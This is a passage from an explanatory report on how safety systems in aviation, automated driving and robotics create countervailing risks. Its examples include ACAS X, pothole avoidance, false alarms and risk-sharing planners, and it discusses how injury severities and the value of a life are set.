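| Predicting robot failures | Learned from labeled examples; it controls nothing | Missed collisions | False alarms |
| Driving reward with a risk term | Learned by trial and error | Hitting vehicles and obstacles | Leaving the road |
| Planner that counts everyone's risk | Planned afresh at each moment; it learns nothing | Risk to the car itself | Risk to other road users |

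### Near-collisions that the system causes

Large airliners worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote its rules by hand. Each instruction moves an aircraft off its path, which can send it toward another aircraft it would have missed.

The planned successor is ACAS X. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how a computer works out its instructions before any flight:

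1. Engineers divide the possible situations into as many as 10 million states, according to the positions and velocities of the two aircraft.
2. A model gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, depending on the instruction. It allows for pilots who respond late.
3. Engineers assign a large cost to a near-collision and a small one to each instruction, with further costs for reversing or strengthening an instruction.
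4. The computer starts at the moment when the aircraft pass each other and works backward, choosing the cheapest instruction in every state.

The calculation at each step is

expected cost of an instruction = its own cost + the average cost of the states it may lead to, weighted by probability.

It takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer. The result is a table, which the aircraft consults once a second.

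Suppose a near-collision carries an invented penalty of 1,000 and an instruction carries a penalty of 1. Two aircraft are approaching at almost the same altitude. If the system orders a climb now, there is a 2 percent chance that the other aircraft also drifts upward and they nearly collide, so the expected penalty is 1 + 20 = 21. If the system waits a second to see which way the other aircraft drifts, the chance of a near-collision falls to 0.5 percent and the expected penalty to 1 + 5 = 6. Waiting is better here, although a second's delay much closer to the meeting point could be disastrous. Kochenderfer and colleagues found this kind of delay in a simplified version of the table, and it surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

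Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, tested a later version on millions of simulated encounters, generated from nine months of US radar records. They counted a near-collision whenever two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. An *unresolved* near-collision happens both with and without the system. An *induced* one happens only with it. For every 1,000 near-collisions that would occur with no system at all, their results work out as follows:

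| | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | 981 | 993 |
| Unresolved | 19.0 | 6.7 |
| Induced | 16.2 | 8.1 |
| Total with the system | 36.0 | 14.8 |

(The published total for TCAS is slightly more than the sum of its parts.)

ACAS X performed better than TCAS on both risks, so it is preferable regardless of how severe each risk is relative to the other. In Wiener's terms, it is a smart airbag rather than a depowered one. But ACAS X causes more than half of the near-collisions that remain, compared with 45 percent for TCAS. Holland and colleagues note that analysts usually pay more attention to near-collisions the system induces, although the cost function they describe assigns the same cost to all near-collisions. In expected harm, induced near-collisions are as bad as those the system fails to prevent.

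#### Tuning the costs

Alerts are themselves a burden because they disrupt traffic and can make pilots distrust the system. More than 80 percent of recorded TCAS alerts occurred during normal operations. To measure this burden, Holland and colleagues replayed more than 100,000 real encounters that had triggered TCAS.

The engineers needed nine rounds of tuning to get a version they were happy with. The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive ones that tell a pilot to climb or descend. Their penalties distinguished too little between alerts, much like an objective that treats all collisions alike. The engineers then added a penalty that grew with the difference between the instructed and current vertical speeds, and milder instructions replaced many of the climbs and descents.

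The first version also reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The engineers increased the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. The final version gave 28 percent fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS and about two-thirds fewer reversals. Holland and colleagues report the reduction in all alerts as 50 percent in one place and 59 percent in another.

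### A cutoff near the ground

The costs in the table have no effect when a separate rule switches the instructions off. On January 29, 2025, an airliner approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The airliner's TCAS warned its pilots of traffic about 20 seconds before the collision but never instructed them to climb or descend, and pilots learn not to maneuver on a traffic warning alone. Wagner's presentation to the NTSB's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), explains that TCAS gives no climb or descend instructions below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending, or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. Engineers set these cutoffs by hand to limit nuisance alerts.

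Like Uber's one-second wait before hard braking, the cutoffs also apply when the danger is real.

The version of ACAS X for airliners has the same cutoffs. When investigators lowered them to 300 feet in simulation, the risk of a near-collision fell by more than 90 percent. Wagner gives no figure for the nuisance alerts that a lower cutoff would add, and an unneeded order to a pilot 400 feet above the ground could itself be dangerous. The NTSB (2026) therefore asked the Federal Aviation Administration to study whether it could lower the cutoffs safely, and to require ACAS X on new and existing airliners. Rorie and Sadler (2026) report in *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* that pilots who spoke with NASA researchers unanimously favored lowering the cutoffs, provided that nuisance alerts near the ground did not increase much.

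### Potholes and the car behind

A car that brakes for a pothole protects its wheels but may be hit from behind. In *Navigating Potholes*, Wang, Piersall and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to account for both risks. The car approaches at 60 to 120 km/h (37 to 75 mph), detects the pothole 10 to 100 meters ahead, and then chooses a speed and a sideways shift within its lane. Another car follows 0.5 to 1.2 seconds behind, and its driver takes about a second to react.

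The reward subtracts points for delay, discomfort, heavy loads on the wheel, and any time the following car is less than three seconds from a rear-end collision. Rear-end risk can count for more than wheel damage, despite having a weight of 10 rather than 20, because its penalty adds up over time while the wheel penalty applies once. If the rear-end penalty adds up over the simulator's 0.02-second steps, a tenth of a second spent one second from a collision loses about 22 points, compared with 20 for hitting the pothole hard enough to reach the wheel's failure limit.

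Wang and colleagues compared the learned policy with a car that held its speed and with three methods that relied mainly on braking and did not take the following car into account. Each method drove the same kinds of scenario 240 times, and in half of those runs the lane had room to avoid the pothole. In that half, the learned policy could steer around the pothole, so it usually did not have to choose between hitting it and risking a rear-end collision. It avoided the pothole 92.5 percent of the time and was never struck from behind, while cars using the braking methods were struck in 11.7 percent of runs.

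The other 120 scenarios had no way around the pothole. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were:

| Method | Wheel load above the failure limit | Struck from behind |
|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 98 | 0 |
| Braking methods | 55 | 16 |
| Learned policy | 64 | 2 |

Compared with the braking methods, the learned policy overloaded the wheel nine more times but prevented 14 rear-end collisions. Wang and colleagues call this a balanced strategy, but whether it is the best one depends on how much worse a rear-end collision is than an overloaded wheel, which they do not specify. If a collision is *s* times as bad, the total harm is 98 for holding speed, 55 + 16*s* for braking and 64 + 2*s* for the learned policy. The learned policy is best of the three when *s* is between about 0.6 and 17, and holding speed is best when *s* is above 17.

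A value above 17 is plausible. Pothole damage typically costs hundreds of dollars, whereas in NHTSA's 2019 figures there was about one injury or death for every four rear-end crashes. However, the upper limit of 17 is based on just two collisions, so the true limit could be as low as 5 or well above 100. The simulator also models only the vertical motion of a single wheel, so a car that breaks a rim at 75 mph never loses control, which makes holding speed look safer than it is.

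The rear-end rates apply only to a car with another close behind. The simulated followers all have a desired speed of about 120 to 130 km/h and keep short gaps. On an empty road, a car using one of the braking methods would never be hit from behind, and the gentler impacts of these methods would make them the better choice.

### How many false alarms is a missed collision worth?

Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, trained software to predict from one-second windows of data whether a simulated robot would get into trouble within the next five seconds. The software raises an alarm but does not steer or stop the robot.

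Ferzana gave straying off course a penalty of 1, a near miss 5 and a collision 25. In the "fixed" version of the training, an example with penalty *c* counts 1 + 2*c* times as much as a safe one, so a collision counts 51 times as much. In the "adaptive" version, the weight also rises with the robot's speed, its closeness to obstacles and the uncertainty of its sensors.

The robot never collided in the first 2,000 runs, so Ferzana weakened its obstacle avoidance and ran 600 more, of which 108 ended in a collision:

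| Training | Windows before a collision that raised an alarm | Safe windows that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No severity weights | 85.0% | 23.5% |
| Fixed weights | 96.6% | 41.3% |
| Adaptive weights | 98.4% | 79.9% |

Switching from fixed to adaptive weights nearly doubled the false alarms and raised the detection rate for windows before a collision by 1.8 percentage points. Ferzana considers adaptive weights defensible only where collisions are "genuinely catastrophic relative to interruption" and recommends fixed weights for most robots.

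The published rates allow a rough check of that judgment. Across the roughly 51,000 safe windows, the adaptive weights add about 19,800 false alarms. They catch about 24 more windows before a collision, or one for every 820 extra false alarms. This comparison slightly understates their benefit, because they also catch many more near misses. On Ferzana's scale, the total severity of everything missed falls by about 5,500. Dividing this by 19,800 gives 0.28, so the change is worthwhile if a false alarm is less than about a quarter as bad as straying off course. A false alarm that makes a warehouse robot pause briefly might meet that standard, but one that makes a car brake on a highway would not.

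Ferzana never gave false alarms a cost, so the experiment measures the countervailing risk without pricing it.

Most of the gain also came from raising the alarm more often, not from more accurate detection. When Ferzana adjusted both versions in the first simulation to give false alarms on about a third of safe windows, the adaptive version caught 98.6 percent of the serious events and the fixed version caught 98.4 percent. As in the braking rule, a higher severity lowers the threshold for acting but adds no information about the surroundings.

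These comparisons used logistic regression, a simple statistical model. A stronger model, XGBoost, did far better without any severity weights. It caught 99.8 percent of the serious events in the first simulation, and its published precision implies false alarms on less than 2 percent of safe windows, compared with 50 percent for the adaptive logistic regression.

### Avoiding traffic by leaving the road

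Abouelazm and colleagues added a risk term to the reward they used to train a car. The car collided less often but left the road more often than one trained on the same reward, including its collision penalty, without the risk term. Both cars drove through intersections that they had not seen in training.

| Traffic density | Collisions without the risk term | Collisions with it | Road exits without the risk term | Road exits with it |
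|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

In the densest traffic, the risk term prevented about 24 collisions per 100 runs and added about 13 road exits. This reduces overall harm unless leaving the road is nearly twice as bad as a collision. As with the rear-end crashes in Hiratsuka and colleagues' test, some of the extra exits could have happened only because the runs lasted longer. But without the risk term, more than a third of the runs in dense traffic avoided a collision and almost none left the road, so this effect must be small.

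The car loses 50 points for leaving the road, at least as many as for any collision, so these penalties alone do not favor leaving the road to avoid one. A plausible explanation for the extra road departures is that the risk term penalizes closeness at every step, which pushes the car sideways long before the penalty for leaving the road applies. Abouelazm and colleagues call these departures a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the trip.

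The simulator ends the run as soon as the car leaves the road, so nobody can tell how bad these exits were. On a real street, the car might stop against a curb or continue into people on the sidewalk.

Whether the trade-off is visible also depends on the baseline. Abouelazm and colleagues trained a third car on an even simpler reward, with no terms for staying in its lane, keeping to a desired speed or comfort. In the densest traffic, it collided in 61.9 percent of runs and left the road in 16.7 percent. The risk-aware car did better on both counts, so a reader who saw only that comparison would miss the trade-off.

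### Whose risk the planner counts

A car that minimizes its own risk may pass the risk on to someone else. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, give the example of a car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The overtaking car estimates a low risk because it can see the other car, but the other driver is taken by surprise. A collision can also harm one party more than the other, as when a car collides with a cyclist.

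Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that can minimize the car's own expected collision severity ("egoistic"), that of the other road users ("altruistic"), or the average of the two ("collective"). In every case it also tries to follow its route at a set speed. They ran it in 683 scenarios with intersections, merges and highway traffic, and recorded all the risks, regardless of which one the planner was minimizing.

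The collective planner raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent compared with the egoistic planner and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent, depending on how well the others could predict the car. In one left turn, the egoistic car went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car stopped and let it pass.

The altruistic planner produced the highest total risk. It put its own car in considerable danger and protected other road users only slightly better than the collective planner did. Leaving passengers out of a planner's objective is the same mistake as leaving out cyclists, since both are people who can be hurt.

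These results are weaker evidence than the counts of near-collisions for ACAS X, because the risks are the planner's own estimates and a planner designed to minimize a quantity can be expected to do well on it. The size of the trade-off between the two risks is more informative, but it depends on two assumptions. Tolksdorf and colleagues chose by hand how uncertain the other drivers were about the car, because almost no good models of this exist. They also had the other vehicles follow fixed paths without reacting. A real driver might brake for the car that cuts in, and might then be hit from behind, but the planner does not account for collisions between other vehicles.

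### Conflicting limits and robots that freeze

Two safety limits that are sensible separately can together leave a machine with no permitted action, as can happen with TCAS. When two aircraft with TCAS meet, each sends the other an instruction not to climb or not to descend, so that they don't both go the same way. With three aircraft, one may receive both instructions at once. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that it may then have to level off. This rule resolves the conflict, but it doesn't take into account which of the other two aircraft is the greater danger.

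The infinite cost on a second reversal removed the behavior that had produced ten reversals in 21 seconds, but it also rules out a second reversal in the rare encounter where one would prevent a collision. The tradeoff was clearly worthwhile in the tests.

A well-known example is the *freezing robot problem*, in which a robot has no permitted path through a crowd and stops. Suppose the robot may take only paths with a collision risk below 1 percent, and each person it passes adds 0.3 percentage points. It can pass three people but not four, so it stops if every path leads past at least four, even though the people would probably have stepped aside. The problem gets worse the further ahead the robot plans, because its uncertainty about where people will be grows with time. A robot that stops in a hospital corridor may block a stretcher or trip someone, and its collision limit does not include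 these risks.

A limit that ranks bad options, as the rulebooks of Censi and colleagues do, would let the robot choose the least risky path. A better model of people would also help, because much of the estimated risk comes from assuming that nobody will make room for the robot.

The driving experiments contain some evidence on excessive hesitation. When other drivers at Tolksdorf and colleagues' T-junctions could predict the altruistic car well, it traveled 51.2 meters on average, and its average distance to the nearest vehicle was 3.96 meters. When they could not predict it well, it became more cautious and made less progress, traveling 46.4 meters, but its distance to the nearest vehicle also fell, to 3.61 meters. The other vehicles never gave way, so results at a real junction might differ.

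Abouelazm and colleagues gave progress a high weight to keep their simulated car from freezing, and it did not freeze. At most 1 percent of runs timed out without the risk term, and practically none did with it.

Training can also leave a car stuck on one precaution when a better one exists. Wang and colleagues report that simple training often produced a car that braked hard for every pothole and never learned to steer around one. Braking reduces the damage straight away, while steering helps only once the car does it well. To address this, they trained the car in two stages. For the first 300 runs, the car mostly met large potholes that were hard to avoid, which taught it how speed affects the impact. It then met a mixture, including many it could avoid. Training in stages was steadier and reached a higher score than training without them.

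### Hazards missing from the simulator

A simulation can count an induced harm only if it includes the person or object that could be harmed. For example, the pothole experiment has no cyclist beside the car when it shifts sideways, so its result of zero collisions in the avoidable scenarios covers only collisions with the car behind.

The developers of ACAS X found one such gap in an early version, which issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS to aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways, an increase of more than a third. The model used to compute the table had not explicitly included parallel approaches, because the aircraft fly close together but are at little risk unless somebody makes a mistake. The engineers noticed the extra alerts by testing the table on recorded flights as well as model-generated encounters. They later built a separate table for these landings.

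Pilots' responses are harder to model than flight paths. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that a system optimized for pilots who always respond in the same way can become less safe when real pilots respond differently. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb, but they descended as an air traffic controller had instructed. The other crew also descended, as TCAS had told them to. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that reversing the second crew's instruction would have prevented the collision, but TCAS did not do so. A simulation in which every pilot obeys TCAS would never have produced this encounter. ACAS X allows for a range of response times, but Holland and colleagues tested it with a standard model of how pilots respond, so the induced rate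 of 8.1 per 1,000 applies to pilots who behave roughly as that model assumes.

More runs do not make the severity values more accurate either, because the experimenter chooses them. Ferzana calls the ratio of 1:5:25 a reasonable engineering judgment and also tried a milder one of 1:2:5. With the milder ratio, the software still caught 96 percent of the serious events, compared with 85 percent without severity weights. So the improvement does not depend on the exact ratio, but the test does not show how much worse a collision is than straying off course.

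## Where severity figures come from

A designer who wants a firmer basis than the judgment behind Ferzana's ratio can use the values governments put on deaths and injuries, data on how badly people are hurt at different speeds, or surveys of what people want cars to do.

### Official valuations

The *value of a statistical life* is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one death on average. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their yearly risk of death by one in 10,000, the value is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, sets the figure at $14.2 million. The department's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a June presentation for grant applicants, still uses the previous year's $13.7 million.

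The figure comes from economists' estimates of how much more employers pay for riskier jobs, after allowing for other differences between jobs and workers. The US Department of Transportation found 15 wage studies that used a good national record of deaths at work, and averaged nine of them (*Revised Departmental Guidance 2016*, 2016). The average was $9.1 million in 2012 dollars, and the department has since raised it in line with prices and real incomes.

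The average depends on which studies the department includes. It dropped two because their estimates, $21.7 million and $36.2 million, were implausibly high. That was probably right, but including them would have raised the average to $12.7 million. The department also tells analysts to test their results with a range of values. Scaled to today's figure, that range is about $8 million to $20 million.

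For injuries, the department uses the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors and crash researchers use to grade injuries from 1 to 6, and counts only a person's worst injury. Nobody has good estimates of what people would pay to avoid each grade. The department therefore uses estimates of how much of a victim's remaining healthy life each grade takes away, and multiplies the value of a statistical life by that fraction. The fractions in FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, are the same as in the 2016 guidance:

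| Worst injury | Fraction of a death | Value at $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |
| 2, moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| 3, serious | 0.105 | $1.5 million |
| 4, severe | 0.266 | $3.8 million |
| 5, critical | 0.593 | $8.4 million |
| 6, unsurvivable | 1 | $14.2 million |

These fractions show how much worse one severity level is than another, which the severity classes of ISO 26262 do not. One death counts as much as about ten serious injuries or 330 minor ones. The fractions have changed over time. *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*, an older federal table, lists a serious injury as 0.081 of a death and a severe one as 0.201.

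### Speed and injury

A designer also needs to know how likely each injury is in a given collision. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, estimated this from 202 crashes in Michigan, California, New Jersey and Texas in which the front of a vehicle hit a pedestrian. Severe crashes were overrepresented in their databases, so they weighted the cases to match the national mix of injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, where both work, gives the results at two speeds in IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024):

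| Impact speed | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or worse | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 46% | 18% | 1% |
| 35 mph | 86% | 67% | 19% |

The curve is steep, so small reductions in speed make a large difference to the risk of death in the Tempe estimates. Interpolating between its published points gives a 34 percent chance of death at 39 mph, the speed at which Uber's car hit the woman. At 35 mph, the estimated impact speed if the car had braked within Uber's limits, the chance is 19 percent. That impact would have had four-fifths of the energy of the actual one, but little more than half the risk of death. At 18 mph, the estimated impact speed if the car had braked immediately at 7 m/s², the chance is about 1 percent.

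The estimates are rough because they come from only 202 crashes. Each extra km/h multiplies the odds of death by 1.13, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.09 to 1.20. Varying that number across its interval, with the others held fixed, gives a risk of death at 35 mph of 11 to 31 percent. An older American curve, from Tefft's *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013), reaches a 10 percent risk of death at 24 mph, whereas the new one reaches it at 31 mph. Monfort and Mueller also left out pedestrians under 16, because a hood hits a child higher on the body, so designers can't use their curve to estimate how severe it is to hit a child.

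Severity also depends on the vehicle. In a crash at 35 mph, a car of median height has a 52 percent chance of causing a serious injury or worse, compared with 91 percent for a pickup of median height. If a fleet operator moved its software from a sedan to a tall van without changing the severity weights, they would be wrong for the van.

People inside cars can survive much faster crashes than people outside them. *Safe speeds* (Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson, 2022) compares road users by the speed at which they collide with the front of a car. A summary by Autoliv, which makes airbags and seat belts, lists the speed limits that would keep the risk of serious injury at 10 percent: 25 km/h (16 mph) where cars meet pedestrians, 20 to 25 km/h where they meet cyclists or motorcyclists, and 55 km/h (34 mph) where two cars could meet head-on.

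Ding, Rizzi and colleagues (2019) found in *Motorcyclist injury risk as a function of real-life crash speed* that a motorcyclist who hits a wide object at a relative speed of 70 km/h (43 mph) has a 20 percent risk of serious injury or worse, compared with 64 percent for a narrow object.

### What people say they want

Wages and crash records don't show how a car should divide risk among people, so some researchers have asked the public. In 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan published *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, based on six online surveys of 1,928 Americans. In one, 76 percent said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people were less willing to buy a car that would do this than one that would protect them.

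Those questions described deaths that were certain to happen, a situation a real car almost never faces. Krügel and Uhl's *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024) comes closer to the designer's problem. In a representative survey in Germany, people used an interactive picture of a traffic situation to choose how a car should drive past other road users. They did not simply minimize the chance of a collision, and they accepted some risk to themselves to protect others. This suggests that the conflict in the earlier surveys is weaker when the choice involves small probabilities of harm.

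Neither study observed what people do. Even the gap in the 2016 surveys is between what people said was moral and what they said they would buy. The US Department of Transportation prefers wage data partly because it reflects actual behavior, and partly because the amounts people give in surveys often don't rise in proportion to the risk. For example, someone who would pay $100 to remove a one in 10,000 risk of death, and also $100 to remove a risk five times as large, implies that a life is worth $1 million in the first case and $200,000 in the second.

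People's actual choices provide some evidence on a related question, how safe a driverless car must be. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites a 2018 survey by Liu and colleagues in which people would tolerate cars four to five times as safe as a human driver, but the broadly acceptable level was a hundred times as safe. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes, which makes its cars between five and six times as safe on that measure, and many people pay to ride in them, although the pedestrians around the cars did not make that choice.

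Surveys are therefore a weak source for a number such as the severity of a broken leg. They are better at showing which ways of sharing risk people would find unacceptable.

### A possible pedestrian and a motorcyclist

Suppose a car of average height is traveling at 35 mph, with a motorcyclist close behind, when its sensors detect something ahead that may be an adult pedestrian. If the car brakes hard, it will stop in time. How likely must it be that the object is a pedestrian for braking to lower expected harm?

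Under the braking rule, the answer is *qR*/*C*, where *C* is now the severity of hitting the pedestrian, *R* is the severity of the motorcyclist's collision with the car, and *q* is the chance of that collision if the car brakes. Severity is in units of one death.

The curve gives a 19 percent chance of death at 35 mph, 48 percent of a serious injury that is not fatal, 19 percent of a moderate one and 14 percent of a minor one. Grading all the nonfatal serious injuries at the lowest level, which slightly favors the motorcyclist,

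*C* = 0.19 × 1 + 0.48 × 0.105 + 0.19 × 0.047 + 0.14 × 0.003 = 0.25.

*R* is harder to estimate. A rider who takes a second to react, and then brakes as hard as the car, would be going about 16 mph faster than the car when they collide. The 10 percent risk of serious injury in Lübbe and colleagues' work applies at a higher closing speed, 25 to 31 mph if both vehicles are moving toward each other at the limit. The figure is still reasonable because a fallen rider may be hit by someone else. If we guess that the 10 percent consists of 1 percent deaths and 9 percent serious injuries, and that another 40 percent of riders suffer moderate injuries and the rest minor ones, then *R* = 0.04.

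If the motorcyclist hits the car one time in five, also a guess, the threshold is 0.2 × 0.04 / 0.25, or 3.2 percent. The car should brake hard if there is more than about a one-in-31 chance that the object is a pedestrian. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Pedestrian probability above which braking is better |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2% |
| Older US curve (32% risk of death) | 2.2% |
| Median-height car (11% risk of death) | 4.8% |
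| Median-height pickup (38% risk of death) | 1.8% |
| Braking only cuts the impact to 20 mph | 3.8% |
| Injury fractions from the 2009 table | 3.0% |
| Rider: 3% deaths, 17% serious, 50% moderate | 5.8% |
| Rider hits the car 2% of the time | 0.3% |
| Rider hits the car 80% of the time | 13% |

The table omits the value of a statistical life because that value multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The threshold is 3.2 percent whether a life is valued at $8 million or $20 million.

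The chance of being struck, *q*, affects the threshold most. It moves the threshold by a factor of 40, while the choice of pedestrian curve moves it by a factor of less than three. The factor of 40 depends on the range chosen for *q*, but that range is realistic, because a rider two seconds back will usually stop in time and one a few feet from the bumper usually won't. A car with rear-facing sensors can measure that gap and immediately remove much of the uncertainty about *q*, but not the uncertainty in the injury curve.

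Braking that only slows the car from 35 to 20 mph would still remove 83 percent of the expected harm to the pedestrian, a benefit that Uber ignored in its design.

The calculation also depends on an accurate estimate of the probability that a pedestrian is present. If the perception software estimated 1 percent when the true figure was 5 percent, the car would keep going when it should brake, even with accurate severity figures.

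Without the motorcyclist, braking mostly causes delay, and the value of a life does matter. The Department of Transportation values travel time at $21.80 per person per hour and assumes 1.52 people per car, so a five-second delay costs 4.6 cents. Hitting the pedestrian costs about $3.5 million. Counting only delay, the car should stop for a one-in-77-million chance of a pedestrian. Leaving aside its rule for forecast collisions, the training reward used by Jaeger and colleagues made a five-second wait worthwhile only if the chance was above about one in three. Including discomfort and wear would raise the threshold based on the department's figures somewhat, but not nearly to one in three.

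### Weights set by judgment

Researchers often skip all of this and pick the weights themselves. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, describe a fast way to calculate the expected severity of a collision. They cover each vehicle with three overlapping circles, for its front, middle and rear, so that the severity can depend on which parts collide. For each pair of circles,

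severity = weight × *m*₁*m*₂ / 2(*m*₁ + *m*₂) × a term for the squared speeds,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses. The weight is 20 when the front of one vehicle hits the middle of the other, 5 when two fronts collide, and 1 for everything else, including a collision with the rear.

The order is sensible. Side impacts are dangerous because a door gives little protection, and the paper cites crash research showing that severity depends on where vehicles collide. But it gives no data to support the values 20, 5 and 1, and it presents the whole severity model as a replaceable example. The paper's contribution is the method of calculation, which takes less than half a millisecond with three circles.

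A weight chosen this way may not have the effect its designer expects. In the paper's tests, a vehicle hit the side of a stationary car at the front, the middle or the rear. Peak risk was highest for the middle, but only 1.75 times as high as for the rear, despite the twentyfold difference in weights. This is probably mostly because the method averages the severities when several circles overlap, and because the other vehicle's position and heading are uncertain.

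The mass term would also make the formula underrate severity in the pedestrian and motorcyclist example. For two 1,000 kg cars, *m*₁*m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂) is 500 kg. It falls to 231 kg if a 300 kg motorcycle and rider replace one of the cars, and to 74 kg if an 80 kg pedestrian does. With the same speeds and weighting factors, the formula would therefore rate hitting a pedestrian about a seventh as severe as hitting a car. This did not affect the results, because the tests involved only cars, but anyone who reused the formula for people outside vehicles would need much larger weighting factors for them.

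Better data exists for some of these cases. Waymo, whose software gave a pole in Phoenix the wrong damage score, has published some of it. *A mechanistic approach to modeling omnidirectional motorcyclist injury risk*, by Schubert, Campolettano and colleagues, uses German crash records from 1999 to 2023 to model injuries to motorcyclists hit by passenger vehicles from any direction.

### Who bears the risk

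A single total for expected harm can hide who is hurt. At the 3.2 percent threshold, a thousand hard stops would spare 32 pedestrians and cause 200 collisions with motorcyclists. The total is the same as if the car had carried on each time, but motorcyclists now bear all of the harm.

Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless car must lower total harm to be acceptable, but that this is not enough. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also cite a 2020 report for the European Commission, which recommended that no category of road user should face more risk than before, even if the total falls. The car adds to the motorcyclists' risk, and so fails that standard, only if it brakes for doubtful objects more often than human drivers do.

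Measuring severity in money is also difficult because it makes lives and property interchangeable. On FMCSA's figures, about 308 truck crashes without injuries cost as much as one fatal crash. By contrast, the 2017 rules of an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry, as summarized by Koopman and Widen, put human life above damage to animals or property when a crash can't be avoided. Because this form of strict priority applies only in such emergencies, tiny risks to life don't outweigh everything else on every trip.

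The commission also barred choosing victims by personal traits such as age or sex and offsetting one victim against another, though it allowed general programming to reduce the number of injuries. The public does not entirely agree, since people in the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected almost 40 million decisions about imaginary crashes, tended to spare the young over the old.

Injury data can unintentionally reintroduce such traits. In Monfort and Mueller's formula, a 70-year-old pedestrian's odds of dying are about 2.5 times those of a 40-year-old hit at the same speed. A car that estimated ages and minimized expected deaths would steer toward the younger of two pedestrians. A designer who wants to follow the German rule has to leave age out of the formula, even though this makes its predictions less accurate.

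American practice is closer to the German rule than the use of money might suggest. The Department of Transportation uses the same value for every life, whatever the person's age or income. Under 2024 guidance, the Consumer Product Safety Commission valued children's lives at twice the adult rate, but it returned to a single value in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

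The German rules give no ratio for weighing harm to the pedestrian against harm to the motorcyclist, since both are people, but the car still has to brake or carry on.

The usual reply to these objections is that every policy implies weights, whether or not anyone states them. If a car brakes only when the chance of a pedestrian is above *p*, and *q* is the chance that the rider hits the car if it brakes, the policy implies that hitting the pedestrian is *q*/*p* times as bad as the rider's collision. With *q* at 20 percent, a braking threshold of 1 percent implies a ratio of 20. A threshold of 50 percent implies a ratio of 0.4, which makes the rider's collision more than twice as bad as running over a pedestrian at 35 mph. Few designers would defend that ratio, but those who set only a detection threshold might never notice it.

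The reply is right that declining to choose a number doesn't avoid the choice, but it doesn't show that only the total matters. A designer can state the weights and also limit the risk to each group, or at least report each group's risk separately. The department similarly tells analysts to list deaths and injuries separately as well as in total. Some policies also don't imply any consistent ratio. For example, no fixed value for a pedestrian's life could produce Uber's sudden switch from hard to gentle braking at its deceleration limit.

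### Listing the harms before weighing them

Severity weights help only if the motorcyclist is on the list of hazards. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, is meant to help engineers catch such omissions during design. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, under the term *safety of the intended functionality*. One example is a system that brakes for a shadow exactly as specified, which ISO 26262 does not cover.

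Under the standard, engineers describe what the system is supposed to do, then identify how that behavior could cause harm and which conditions could trigger it. For example, an emergency braking system might mistake a shadow on the road for an obstacle and brake hard when a motorcyclist is half a second behind. The engineers then judge whether the risk is acceptable, change the design if it is not, and test the system both in situations they know to be dangerous and in ones they may not have thought of.

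The standard leaves room for different ways of finding the hazards. One method, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT, asks four questions about every action a system can take. Applied to two precautions from earlier crashes, they produce:

| How the action could be unsafe | Emergency braking | Pulling over after a collision |
|---|---|---|
| The system does not take it when needed | The car hits a pedestrian | The car sits in a live traffic lane |
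| It takes it when this causes harm | A motorcyclist hits a car that braked for a shadow | The car drags someone trapped underneath |
| It takes it too early or too late | A one-second check uses up the stopping distance | The car moves before remote staff have looked |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | The car stays stopped in its lane after the object has gone | The car keeps driving although something is holding it back |

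The first row is the target risk, and most of the others are countervailing risks. Filling in the table doesn't require an injury curve or a value for a life. Each entry is a term the objective should contain or a situation the tests should include.

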